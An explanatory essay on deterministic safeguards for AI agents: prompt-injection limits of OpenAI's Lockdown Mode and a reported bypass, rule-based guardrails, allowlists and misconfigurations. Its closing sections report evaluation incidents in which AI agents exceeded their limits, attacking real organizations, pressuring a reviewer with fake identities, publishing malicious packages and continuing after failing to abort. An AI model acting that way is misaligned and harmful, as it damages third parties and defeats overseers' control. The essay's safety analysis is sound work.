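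The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT doesn't contact live websites. It switches off agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web, and deep research, in which it compiles long reports from many sources. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web. Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing tool.

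Many other features stay on. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organization, administrators decide which connected apps people can use, and Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them all.

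The table sorts OpenAI's main statements by the claim each one makes or limits. "Exfiltration" means getting data out of a system without permission.

| Statement | Where it appears | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The mode "deterministically disables certain tools and capabilities" | February announcement | Repeatability and, by implication, correct code |
| When browsing, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" | February announcement | Interception, for browsing only |
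| OpenAI disables some features entirely when it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" | February announcement | Prevention |
| Administrators choose the apps, and the actions within them, that people can use | February announcement | Intended settings, which depend on the customer |
| People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for one chat | Current help page | Intended settings, which depend on the user |
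| The mode does not affect network access in Codex | Current help page | Interception, with one product excluded |
| Injected instructions can still cause a wrong answer | Current help page | Prevention, limited to leaks |
| The mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" | Current help page | Prevention, with no guarantee |

The February statement about "data safety" makes the strongest claim. If OpenAI switches off features for which it lacks strong guarantees, readers can reasonably infer that the remaining features have them, but this does not hold for apps. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that apps are a major risk because they can have network access. OpenAI let administrators keep them because some important work depends on them.

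The code that applies the administrator's choice of apps and actions is deterministic, but the protection also depends on the administrator's judgment. On its help page, OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action in an app they don't trust. Even in a trusted app, it advises against enabling actions that write or change something unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Suppose the shop's staff use ChatGPT with an app that posts public replies to product reviews. If the administrator leaves posting enabled, injected instructions could cause ChatGPT to publish a customer's address, even though Lockdown Mode worked as designed.

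OpenAI's wording has become more cautious. In a February text quoted by Privacy Guides, the company described the mode as "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker, but warned that the mode did not deterministically keep injected instructions from reaching ChatGPT. By 5 June, when the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the help page, OpenAI was describing the mode there as "limiting" those requests. The word "deterministic" no longer appears on that page. The February announcement is still online with its original wording, below a June update in which OpenAI writes that the setting "reduces" the ways an attack could expose information.

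The current help page also lists the remaining risks: enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a failure of interception. The security company Check Point had found that another ChatGPT feature could be used to bypass the mode, a flaw OpenAI fixed on 18 September. The February promise to disable certain tools could be true throughout because it concerned only those tools, but the broader promise to prevent outbound requests was not true throughout.

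### The case for fixed rules

Rule-based safeguards can still be a good choice. Their main advantage over a reviewing model is that an attacker can't change their decisions with a persuasive argument. Suppose a forged email makes such a convincing case for an urgent $4,000 refund that both the agent's model and the reviewing model approve it. The $500 rule still blocks the refund because it checks only the amount.

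Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode for this reason. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from stealing data. Willison considers the ability to send information out by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He considers it crucial that Lockdown Mode does this without relying on AI systems, because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert them. But he also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

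Fixed rules are also easier to examine. The shop's owner can read the refund limit and ask whether $500 is the right number. Testing is more informative too. If the rule refuses a $501 refund once, it will refuse the same request in the same state every time, whereas one correct verdict from the reviewing model is weak evidence about its next verdict on a slightly different email. A few tests don't cover every amount, so they can miss an error like the text-comparison mistake, but a programmer who read the code would probably notice it. Nobody can read a language model's internal numbers and find the forged emails it will miss.

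The strongest rules remove an ability. If the shop took the refund tool away from its agent overnight, there would be no threshold to mistype and no amounts to compare. The shop would only have to make sure the agent had no other way to pay. Much of Lockdown Mode works like this. For example, it switches off agent mode, so users lose that feature.

Safety engineers have long preferred this kind of protection. In workplace safety, the "hierarchy of controls" ranks removing a hazard above putting a barrier around it, and a barrier above instructions to workers, who may forget or ignore them. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a study that applies ideas from safety engineering to AI "guardrails", a common name for safeguards, because the usual idea of a guardrail may be too simple. One approach to building dependable systems is to trust AI components as little as possible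 and guard them with simpler systems, some of them highly assured conventional components.

An engineered control is "assured" when people have gathered good evidence that it works, for instance by reviewing its design, testing it and checking how it is installed. Engineers can assure the shop's $500 rule in this way, but the fact that the rule is deterministic doesn't mean they have. An untested rule behind a gateway in log-only mode is not assured, even if its answers are repeatable.

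### Whether the word hides anything

Companies that call a safeguard "deterministic" mostly state the limits of that claim. Google's engineers warn about unanticipated situations, Microsoft restricts its guarantee to particular attacks, and OpenAI now says that Lockdown Mode guarantees nothing about leaks. AWS is the least clear of the four about these limits. Its promise of "strong guarantees" is defensible as a claim about enforcement, but AWS leaves customers to work out for themselves that a rule can be wrong even when it is perfectly enforced.

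Other people's summaries of a product can still leave out its limits. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* includes a summary that describes the mode as blocking all connections to the internet and external services, and so preventing leaks. That is more than OpenAI promised, since some organizations keep their apps and Codex keeps its network access. Privacy Guides, by contrast, wrote that the mode reduces the risk without eliminating it. Two articles can't show how most readers understand such announcements, and the word "deterministic" may not have caused The Decoder's overstatement, since its summary doesn't contain the word.

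The companies also use "deterministic" to mean different things. In InfoQ's description of Cedar, it means only repeatability. Microsoft calls a defense deterministic if it can guarantee that a particular attack fails. A rule that approves every $4,000 refund because of a mistyped limit meets the first definition but not the second. If a supplier tells the shop that its safeguards are deterministic, the shop can't tell from the word alone which meaning the supplier intends.

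The noun after "deterministic" is often a better guide to what is being claimed than the word itself. "Deterministic enforcement" reasonably describes code that applies a rule the same way each time, but "deterministic guarantees of data safety" is a claim about harm. That claim needs evidence that the check covers every route, that the code and settings are right, and that the rule itself stops the leaks that matter.

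## Gaps between the written rule and the harm it is meant to prevent

A specification gap is a harmful action that the written rule permits, so it can happen even when the code enforces the rule exactly. For example, the shop's $500 limit permits every wrongful refund of $500 or less.

Industrial control systems have a long record of this problem. In *Out of control* (second edition, 2003), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed 34 incidents and traced each to the stage of work that mainly caused it. The specification was the main cause of 15 incidents (44%). Changes after the system entered service accounted for 21%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The shop can't use these shares to predict how its own safeguards will fail, because the incidents are few and all happened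 before AI agents existed. But they are a good reason to check the specification itself, as well as whether the code meets it.

### From a hazard to a check

To turn a worry about some harm into a working check, someone names the hazard, derives a requirement from it, writes the requirement as a formal rule, and connects the rule to the data it needs. Something can go missing at each step, as the shop's refund rule shows.

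| Step | At the shop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent pays refunds that the shop doesn't owe | Other harms, such as an email that reveals a customer's address |
| Requirement | No single refund over $500 | Smaller wrongful refunds, and how many of them there are |
| Formal rule | Permit a refund if the amount is at most 500 | The currency, if the shop starts selling in pounds |
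| Data at the check | The amount and order number in the agent's request | Earlier refunds, and whether the jacket is really torn |

The biggest gap arises when the shop writes the requirement. The shop wants to prevent refunds it doesn't owe, but code can't determine from a request whether a refund is owed, so the shop bases the rule on the amount. The amount is an imperfect proxy, but a sensible one because large refunds cost more when they are wrong.

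If the agent pays eleven wrongful refunds of $450 in a day, the shop loses $4,950 and every request passes the rule. Lowering the limit to $100 wouldn't solve this, because the agent could still pay any number of $99 refunds. A rule that applies to each request separately cannot limit the daily total, because that total also depends on the day's other payments.

The shop would need to store a running total. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a rule of this kind for an assistant that makes payments. If T is the amount already refunded today, a is the amount requested and c is the daily cap, the check permits the refund only if

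T + a ≤ c.

With a cap of $2,000, four refunds of $450 total $1,800. A fifth would bring the total to $2,250, so the check blocks it. For this to work, the total has to carry over between customer conversations, and the date has to come from a clock the agent can't influence.

The new rule also has gaps. The total resets at midnight, so the agent could pay $2,000 just before and $2,000 just after. Ray's version caps the total for each recipient, which would let the agent pay $2,000 to each of ten accounts. The shop can add rules for these cases, but only once somebody has thought of them.

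Sometimes the fact a check needs exists but is never passed to it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, worked with an airline agent whose tool for canceling tickets took only a ticket number. They had to add the customer's ID to the request to check that the ticket belonged to the person asking. They made similar additions to 6 of the agent's 16 tools.

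A rule's reliability also depends on who supplies its data. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between two sources in a rule about bulk discounts. The customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the agent's model can't alter, and the order quantity comes from the model's own request. Another rule in the post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order and reads the order date from the request. If a forged email gives a false recent date and the model copies it, the rule will correctly compare the wrong date and allow the refund. The shop could close this gap by looking up the date in its order database.

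No database records whether the jacket arrived torn. For that, the shop has to rely on somebody's judgment, or on a model's.

### How many requirements rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how much rule-based safeguards, which they call "symbolic guardrails", can achieve. They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no explicit safety requirements, and another 19 gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what counts as unsafe. Only seven translated hazards into requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions.

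The researchers then examined which requirements code could enforce for agents in three benchmarks. The agent in τ²-Bench serves airline customers, the one in CAR-bench is a voice assistant in a car, and the one in MedAgentBench works with medical records. MedAgentBench came without a safety policy, so the researchers used AI models to draft one. Part of the draft came from an automated hazard analysis, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many were probably duplicates or trivial, and the researchers kept only a small random sample. Even so, the count suggests that a one-page policy can leave out a lot.

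Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. That included 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Most needed only simple checks, such as confirming whether a flight has departed before letting the agent cancel it. Five needed a record of earlier events or a way to track where information had gone.

The researchers consider 74% a conservative estimate, since other engineers might find ways to enforce more of the requirements. But those requirements were for agents with narrow jobs, and somebody had already stated them fairly precisely. The figure doesn't mean that rules would stop 74% of harmful actions. The share of harmful actions a rule would stop, called its coverage, also depends on how often each type of harm occurs and on which harms are missing from the policy.

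The other 33 requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One barred the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. The researchers suggest a stricter substitute that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this version perfectly because its meaning is slightly different, but a customer who writes "please pay me back for the delay" would get nothing.

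### What "prevented by construction" covers

In their final experiment, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the rules enforced. The agents had the full policy in their instructions in both cases, so the comparison shows what enforcement adds to instructions alone. For medical records, they also tested a version without enforced rules in which the agent wrote its own general web requests instead of using specific tools.

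| Task and model | Runs with a violation, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, general requests | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5, specific tools | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |
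| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5, general requests | 78% | Not measured | Not measured |

Without the rules, 20% to 78% of runs broke at least one requirement that code could have enforced. Even GPT-5, the stronger model, broke at least one in 23% of the ordinary medical-records runs with specific tools, although none of those tasks tested whether a user could get it to break the policy.

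With the rules in place, task success rose in every comparison, although the increase was statistically significant only for the car assistant and for medical records with specific tools. The researchers suggest that refusals help because the agent learns which requirement it broke and can try a permitted route. In the transaction study that Dantas and colleagues describe, however, blocked agents mostly turned to other unsafe routes. Explanatory refusals may partly account for this difference.

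With the rules in place, the researchers report zero violations in every case. They inferred this figure instead of measuring it, writing that the rules prevent violations "by construction" because the code rejects every request that breaks one. That is reasonable for the rules they wrote, but those rules don't cover every enforceable requirement. For medical records, 34 of the 57 relevant requirements were enforceable. The researchers wrote rules for 23 of them, and the benchmark already enforced one more. The other ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A run in which the agent ordered a drug in the wrong unit could therefore still count as free of violations.

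For the car assistant, CAR-bench's score for following the whole policy offers a partial check on the claim, though the score relies partly on an AI judge. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when the rules were added. The remaining reported violations may be mistakes by the judge or breaches of requirements that the rules didn't cover. Neither measure would detect a harm that the policy didn't mention.

### What a check can enforce exactly

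Hong and colleagues classified requirements by hand. Ray asks more generally which policies a check could enforce exactly, stopping every violation without interfering with agents that comply.

Ray models a gate that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect, using a record of the actions already taken. The gate can enforce a policy exactly only if every violation has a first action that breaks the policy, and the gate can detect that action from its stored values, its counters and any facts supplied to it. The daily refund cap meets both conditions, since the first bad action is the refund that takes the total over the cap.

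A gate that allows or blocks each action when the agent requests it can't reliably enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent requests the payment, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. If the gate allows the payment, it can't reverse it later, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied.

The result also assumes that the facts supplied to the gate are true. One of Ray's example policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Code can check the list exactly, but an AI model has to judge whether the email contains personal information. The model will sometimes be wrong, and the gate's guarantee holds only when it is right.

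Relying on a model's judgment can mean blocking many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 AI judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. When Ray tuned one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10% of harmful instructions, it missed about 1% but also blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, mostly because the sample was small. The tuning method used half of the harmful examples, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to support a 5% limit.

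Ray also shows that software can't always check a set of rules in advance. When rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. An algorithm exists for a simpler class, in which totals only rise and the rules compare them with fixed limits. The shop's daily cap is in this class. If the shop started subtracting reversed refunds from the total, the cap would fall outside the class, and Ray's method would no longer be guaranteed to work.

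### Reading a program and watching it run

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) reaches a compatible result from a different starting point. It compares a guard, which reads a model's output before anyone uses it, with a monitor, which watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop any of them.

A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists only if some algorithm can decide whether a given text is forbidden. An algorithm can easily check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would do harm when run.

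No guard can read every possible refund script for the shop and correctly determine whether it would ever request a refund over $500. For any calculation, someone could write a script that performs the calculation and then requests a $501 refund. That script breaks the rule if and only if the calculation finishes, so a guard that could judge every script could also determine whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it.

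A monitor can block a $501 refund when the script requests it, without having to predict the request. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can be exact if its designers list the harmful actions and it can observe and stop every action. This is a good argument for the shop's design, in which the gateway checks the refund request itself.

Amer and colleagues describe the limits of the impossibility result. Real models produce outputs of limited length, and for those a perfect guard exists in principle, although it may not be practical to build. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a guard will be wrong. It shows that some errors are unavoidable for certain policies, but these could be rare in ordinary use, so the halting problem is not an adequate explanation for the 5% miss rate of the shop's reviewing model.

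As Amer and colleagues write, "Guaranteed policy compliance is not guaranteed overall safety." A policy can fail to cover a harm, and it can also cause one by blocking something useful. For example, the shop's email allowlist might stop the agent from warning a customer whose account someone has stolen. Both papers start from an existing policy, so neither can establish that it was the right one.

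### Translating plain language into rules

On AWS's platform, a language model converts a plain-language policy into rules in the Cedar language. Software then checks that the rules refer only to tools and inputs that exist. A second program, Cedar Analysis, converts each rule into a mathematical formula and searches for logical errors, and the results guide corrections. When a customer attaches the rules to a gateway, the analysis runs again on the whole set.

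AWS gives several examples of errors that this process can find:

- A refund rule applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members. Nobody can be both, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
- A discount rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold members, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same people. The prohibition takes priority, so the permission has no effect.
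- A change that looks like a tightening is really a loosening. A rule used to refuse bulk discounts on limited-edition products. After an edit, it refuses them only for orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 now gets the discount.

People easily miss such errors, especially across hundreds of rules, but all of them are visible in the rules, and finding them doesn't require knowing what the customer wanted. The analysis can't detect a mistyped limit, or a limit of $500 per request that should have been $500 a day. Comparing two versions of a rule helps more because it gives a person a specific change to consider, but that person still has to know which version is right.

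AWS writes that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The analysis can provide certainty about what the rules permit, but it cannot show whether those rules match what the customer intended.

Cedar is easy to analyze partly because it has no loops and stores nothing between requests. These limits also keep its decisions fast, but the shop would have to keep its daily total somewhere else.

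AWS reports that its checks significantly improve the accuracy of the translated rules, but gives no figure. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although such translations are usually grammatical. A planning language has to describe how each action changes the world, which is harder than writing a refund limit. They also give most of their survey's main findings the lowest grade of certainty. The exact percentages may not apply to Cedar, but a translation can pass every formal check and still be wrong.

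### Actions that a tool-call check misses

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,361 policies from the instruction files that developers wrote for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. One example is "Never push to main directly", which protects the main copy of the code.

About 17% of the policies concerned only reasoning or communication, such as asking the agent to explain itself. Checking another 38% required reading the contents of a file. A check on a single command, file access or network connection could handle 29%. The remaining 16% depended on several events, as in "Run the full test suite before committing", where committing means saving a finished change. A check that reads only the request to commit cannot detect whether the agent ran the tests or edited the code again afterwards. Of the 64 projects, 81% had at least one policy of this last kind.

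Most policies also left out details that a rule would need. Among those that software could check, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. For instance, "the full test suite" doesn't name a command, so whoever writes the rule has to find out which one the project uses.

Another gap comes from where the check is placed. A safeguard that intercepts tool calls can inspect a request to run a script, but not what the script does once it starts. If the agent earlier wrote a script that commits code, running that script doesn't trigger a rule against commit requests. The shop has the same problem with its refund scripts, which is one reason its sandbox cuts them off from the network.

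Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe every program the agent starts. They tested it on 190 recorded sequences of work, 114 of which contained violations. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. The three safeguards that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and almost none when the forbidden action was hidden inside another program.

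ActPlane's rules can also fail to match the policies they are meant to enforce. An AI agent translated all 607 policies that the system could enforce into rules, and every rule passed the compiler, the program that turns rules into working checks. In the detection test, however, some rules written by another AI agent were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. After the agent revised its rules using the missed cases, detection rose to 95%, but the researchers measured this on the same cases, so the improvement on new ones may be smaller. Zheng and colleagues also note that a rule naming one program doesn't cover a different program that does the same job.

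### Internet access for downloading tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a specification gap in one of its own evaluations. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and disabled some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do.

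In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

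None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. AISI had permitted internet access for one purpose, but the permission covered almost anything an agent could do online. AISI did not anticipate that agents would use this access against real people, and it had not told the agents to avoid doing so.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", meaning that the agent was able to do more than people meant to authorize. Bhushan contrasts it with containment failures, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The distinction is useful because the sandbox had not failed here, so strengthening it would not have helped.

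The permission was equally broad in all 122 runs, but AISI found misuse in only 10. Anyone who examined only the other 112 could have concluded that the setup was safe. AISI also explains that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A specification can therefore become inadequate even if nobody changes it, as happened when Ariane 4's software was reused on the faster Ariane 5.

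Besides the wide permission, a misconfigured prompt contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions, so the models' own choices mattered too. In October, AISI published separate follow-ups on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

AISI is now adding detailed network controls like those it already used in its other evaluations, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. It will also require a specific justification for internet access. A rule for downloads has to restrict what the agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can reach, because agents often download tools from the same code-sharing sites where people post and review changes. The most serious actions in this incident took place on one of those sites, GitHub,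 and a list of approved sites that included GitHub would still have permitted them.

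## Wrong allowlists, wrong settings and bugs in the enforcing code

A safeguard can fail even when its owner has a sound rule in mind. Suppose the shop wants the scripts in its sandbox to connect only to one supplier of exchange rates. An employee might put the domain of the supplier's hosting company on the allowlist, which would also let the scripts reach every other website hosted there. Even with the right list, the employee might switch it off during a test and forget to switch it back on. And even if the list and settings are both right, the code that compares addresses with the list could contain a mistake, or one kind of connection might never pass through that code.

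These are all systematic failures, so if the shop builds ten servers from the same template, all ten will let the same forbidden connection through. Each fault needs its own kind of search, because someone who reads the allowlist may notice the broad entry but won't learn that the list is switched off.

### Allowlist entries that permit too much

An allowlist entry names a website or a program, but the possible harm depends on everything that website or program can do. A website may host files from anyone with an account, or forward requests to other addresses. A program meant for reading files may also be able to start other programs or send data over the network. Whoever adds the entry usually has one use in mind and may not know about the others.

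The largest measurement of this problem comes from web browsers. In a cross-site scripting attack, someone gets a script into another site's page, for example through a product review, and visitors' browsers run it as if the site's owner had written it. To limit such attacks, a site can send the browser a set of rules called a Content Security Policy, which often lists the domains from which the browser may load scripts.

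In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google searched a company index of about 106 billion pages and found these policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. Only 26,011 of the policies were distinct, because many hosts shared one. A single policy appeared on more than 600,000 small shops on the same e-commerce platform. The researchers checked automatically whether each distinct policy would stop an injected script.

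| Policies | Number | Unsafe domain on the script list | Would not stop an injected script |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| In force and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 79.2% | 94.7% |
| Strict policies | 2,437 | 41.7% | 51.1% |

Most of the failures in the first two rows come from a keyword, "unsafe-inline", that allows any script written directly into the page, whatever domains the policy lists. Sites probably use it because their existing pages need it. The strict policies have neither this keyword nor an entry that allows every domain, so they are a fairer test of allowlists. About 42% of them still listed a domain hosting material that an attacker could misuse. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often, 14 hosted such material, although two of those were dangerous only in combination with another common keyword. Several of the 15 belonged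 to Google.

These percentages are shares of policies, so they can't be used as probabilities of failure on demand. A weak policy matters only if the page also has a flaw that lets an attacker insert a script, and many pages may have none. The researchers believe the true share of unsafe lists is higher, because the automated check looked only for certain known problems.

Very short lists were still quite safe, but the median policy listed 12 domains, and 94.8% of policies of that length failed the check. Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep a long list secure for a complex site. They recommended marking each approved script with an unpredictable one-time code, so that the approval covers one script instead of everything a domain hosts.

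An entry can also become unsafe after someone has added it. Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains. They found that even lists that looked secure could fail because they contained expired or mistyped domains, which somebody else can register. If the shop's exchange-rate supplier went out of business, the allowlist would admit whoever bought the supplier's domain.

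Two newer sources count the keyword "unsafe-inline" but not unsafe domains, so it isn't clear whether the lists themselves have improved since 2016. In its 2025 data, HTTP Archive's *Security* reports policies on 21.9% of sites and the keyword in 92% of the script rules, although browsers ignore it in some cases. On 13 June 2026, Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted it in 46.8% of 170,057 policies. This figure is probably lower because Report URI included the many policies that don't restrict scripts at all. Report URI sells tools for monitoring such policies, so it has an interest in showing that they are weak. In its documentation page *Web Mitigation Metrics*, Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, still describes lists of hosts as mostly ineffective against attack.

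### Errors in firewall rules

Company firewalls, which permit or block connections between networks, have similar problems. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of firewall rules that companies used between 2003 and 2005. Wool didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so checked each set for 36 clear violations of accepted practice.

Forty-two percent of these firewalls let outsiders reach Microsoft file-sharing services that internet worms were known to attack. More than 60% had a rule that allowed any kind of traffic to any destination. Some errors were omissions, such as forgetting to name a port, the number that identifies a service such as email, in a rule on a Cisco firewall. The firewall then opened every port.

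More complex sets of rules had more errors. For one of the two brands in the study, Wool defined complexity C as the number of rules times the number of network connections on the firewall, plus the number of named machines and groups. For the other, C was roughly the length of the configuration file. Across both brands, the number of error types followed the approximate formula

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(C) − 10.

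A firewall with a complexity of 100 would have about 6 of the 36 errors, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14. Wool therefore recommended several small firewalls over one large one.

The companies in the sample had bought software to audit their firewalls, some apparently because they could no longer manage the rules, so the sample may include unusually bad firewalls. The data are also more than twenty years old. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about agents, but the web study found the same relationship between length and error in a different technology a decade later, so it is reasonable to expect it in an agent's permissions too.

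### Allowlists for agents

Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, and their allowlists often name commands that may run without the user's approval. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reported that the list built into Claude Code was too broad, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. Because the list came with the product, every copy of an affected version had the same fault.

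Users also copy configuration from each other. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public software projects that use coding agents and found that about 10% of the agent configuration was an exact duplicate, excluding copies of whole projects. About three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organizations. However, a search of the same files for permission settings found only 31 confirmed instances. The study is therefore good evidence that developers copy agent instructions, but weak evidence that faulty permissions spread this way.

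Narrower allowlist entries reduce the problem. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, does this. When a user chooses "always allow" for a command that saves a change with the program git, OpenCode allows only that kind of git command in future, instead of everything git can do. It relies on a table of about 130 entries that a language model wrote. A mistake in the table would give every user the same overly broad permission.

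Testing can also reveal entries that nobody needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that removes a permission requested by a coding agent's rules and runs the task again in the restricted sandbox. If the task still succeeds, the tool reports the permission as suspicious. The shop could run a similar test by replacing the hosting company's domain with the supplier's exact address and checking that the exchange rates still load. This method can't find a permission that is both necessary and dangerous, because removing it would break the task. To find those, somebody has to work out what else the listed site or program can do.

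### Settings that nobody intended

A wrong setting often begins as a temporary one. For example, a developer may test a rule in log-only mode, and nobody later switches it to blocking. Report URI found a large example in DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell mail servers how to treat forged emails that claim to come from the domain. Of 398,597 sites with a DMARC record, 51.4% asked mail servers only to report forgeries, not to block them or set them aside. Some owners may have chosen this deliberately, but the records don't show which ones.

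Other wrong settings are defaults that the owner never examined. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode by default allows nearly everything inside the project folder and asks about only a few kinds of action, while OpenAI's Codex has the opposite default. A developer who switches from Codex to OpenCode and assumes the protections are similar will have a weaker safeguard without changing any setting.

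Defaults can also correct many installations at once. In an earlier study of 37 sets of firewall rules, Wool found slightly fewer errors in newer versions of one company's product. Wool attributes this to better default settings, because the later study, which counted only errors in rules that administrators write themselves, found no improvement with newer versions. Report URI describes a similar pattern on the web, where protections that hosting companies switched on by default spread quickly, while those that required work from each site's owner spread more slowly.

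Settings faults are harder to track than bugs. A bug in a product usually receives a public identifier (most commonly a CVE), a list of affected versions and a fix, but nobody notifies the shop that its gateway is in log-only mode. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) points out that unsafe defaults and excessive permissions can expose a system even when no software function is broken.

The most direct way to find such a fault is to attempt the forbidden action on the live system. An employee could create a test order, have the agent request a $501 refund for it, and check both the gateway's log and the bank account. The log alone is not enough, because it would show a refusal even in log-only mode.

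### Internet access left open in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Each test asked a model to find hidden information by breaking into a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Neither company knew about the connection.

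The intended rule of no internet access was sound, unlike the overly wide permission in AISI's incident.

A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and brought the total to seven runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

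The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they kept attacking those systems. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this view in September after a fuller assessment, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

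The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it had received. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

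The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it usually continued when the researchers repeated the run. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access for a separate investigation.

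The open connection had a definite cause that people could remove, which is the straightforward remedy in functional safety. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' conduct has no comparable remedy so far, because Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Isolating the test environments would protect outside organizations from these tests, but it would not make a model less reckless elsewhere.

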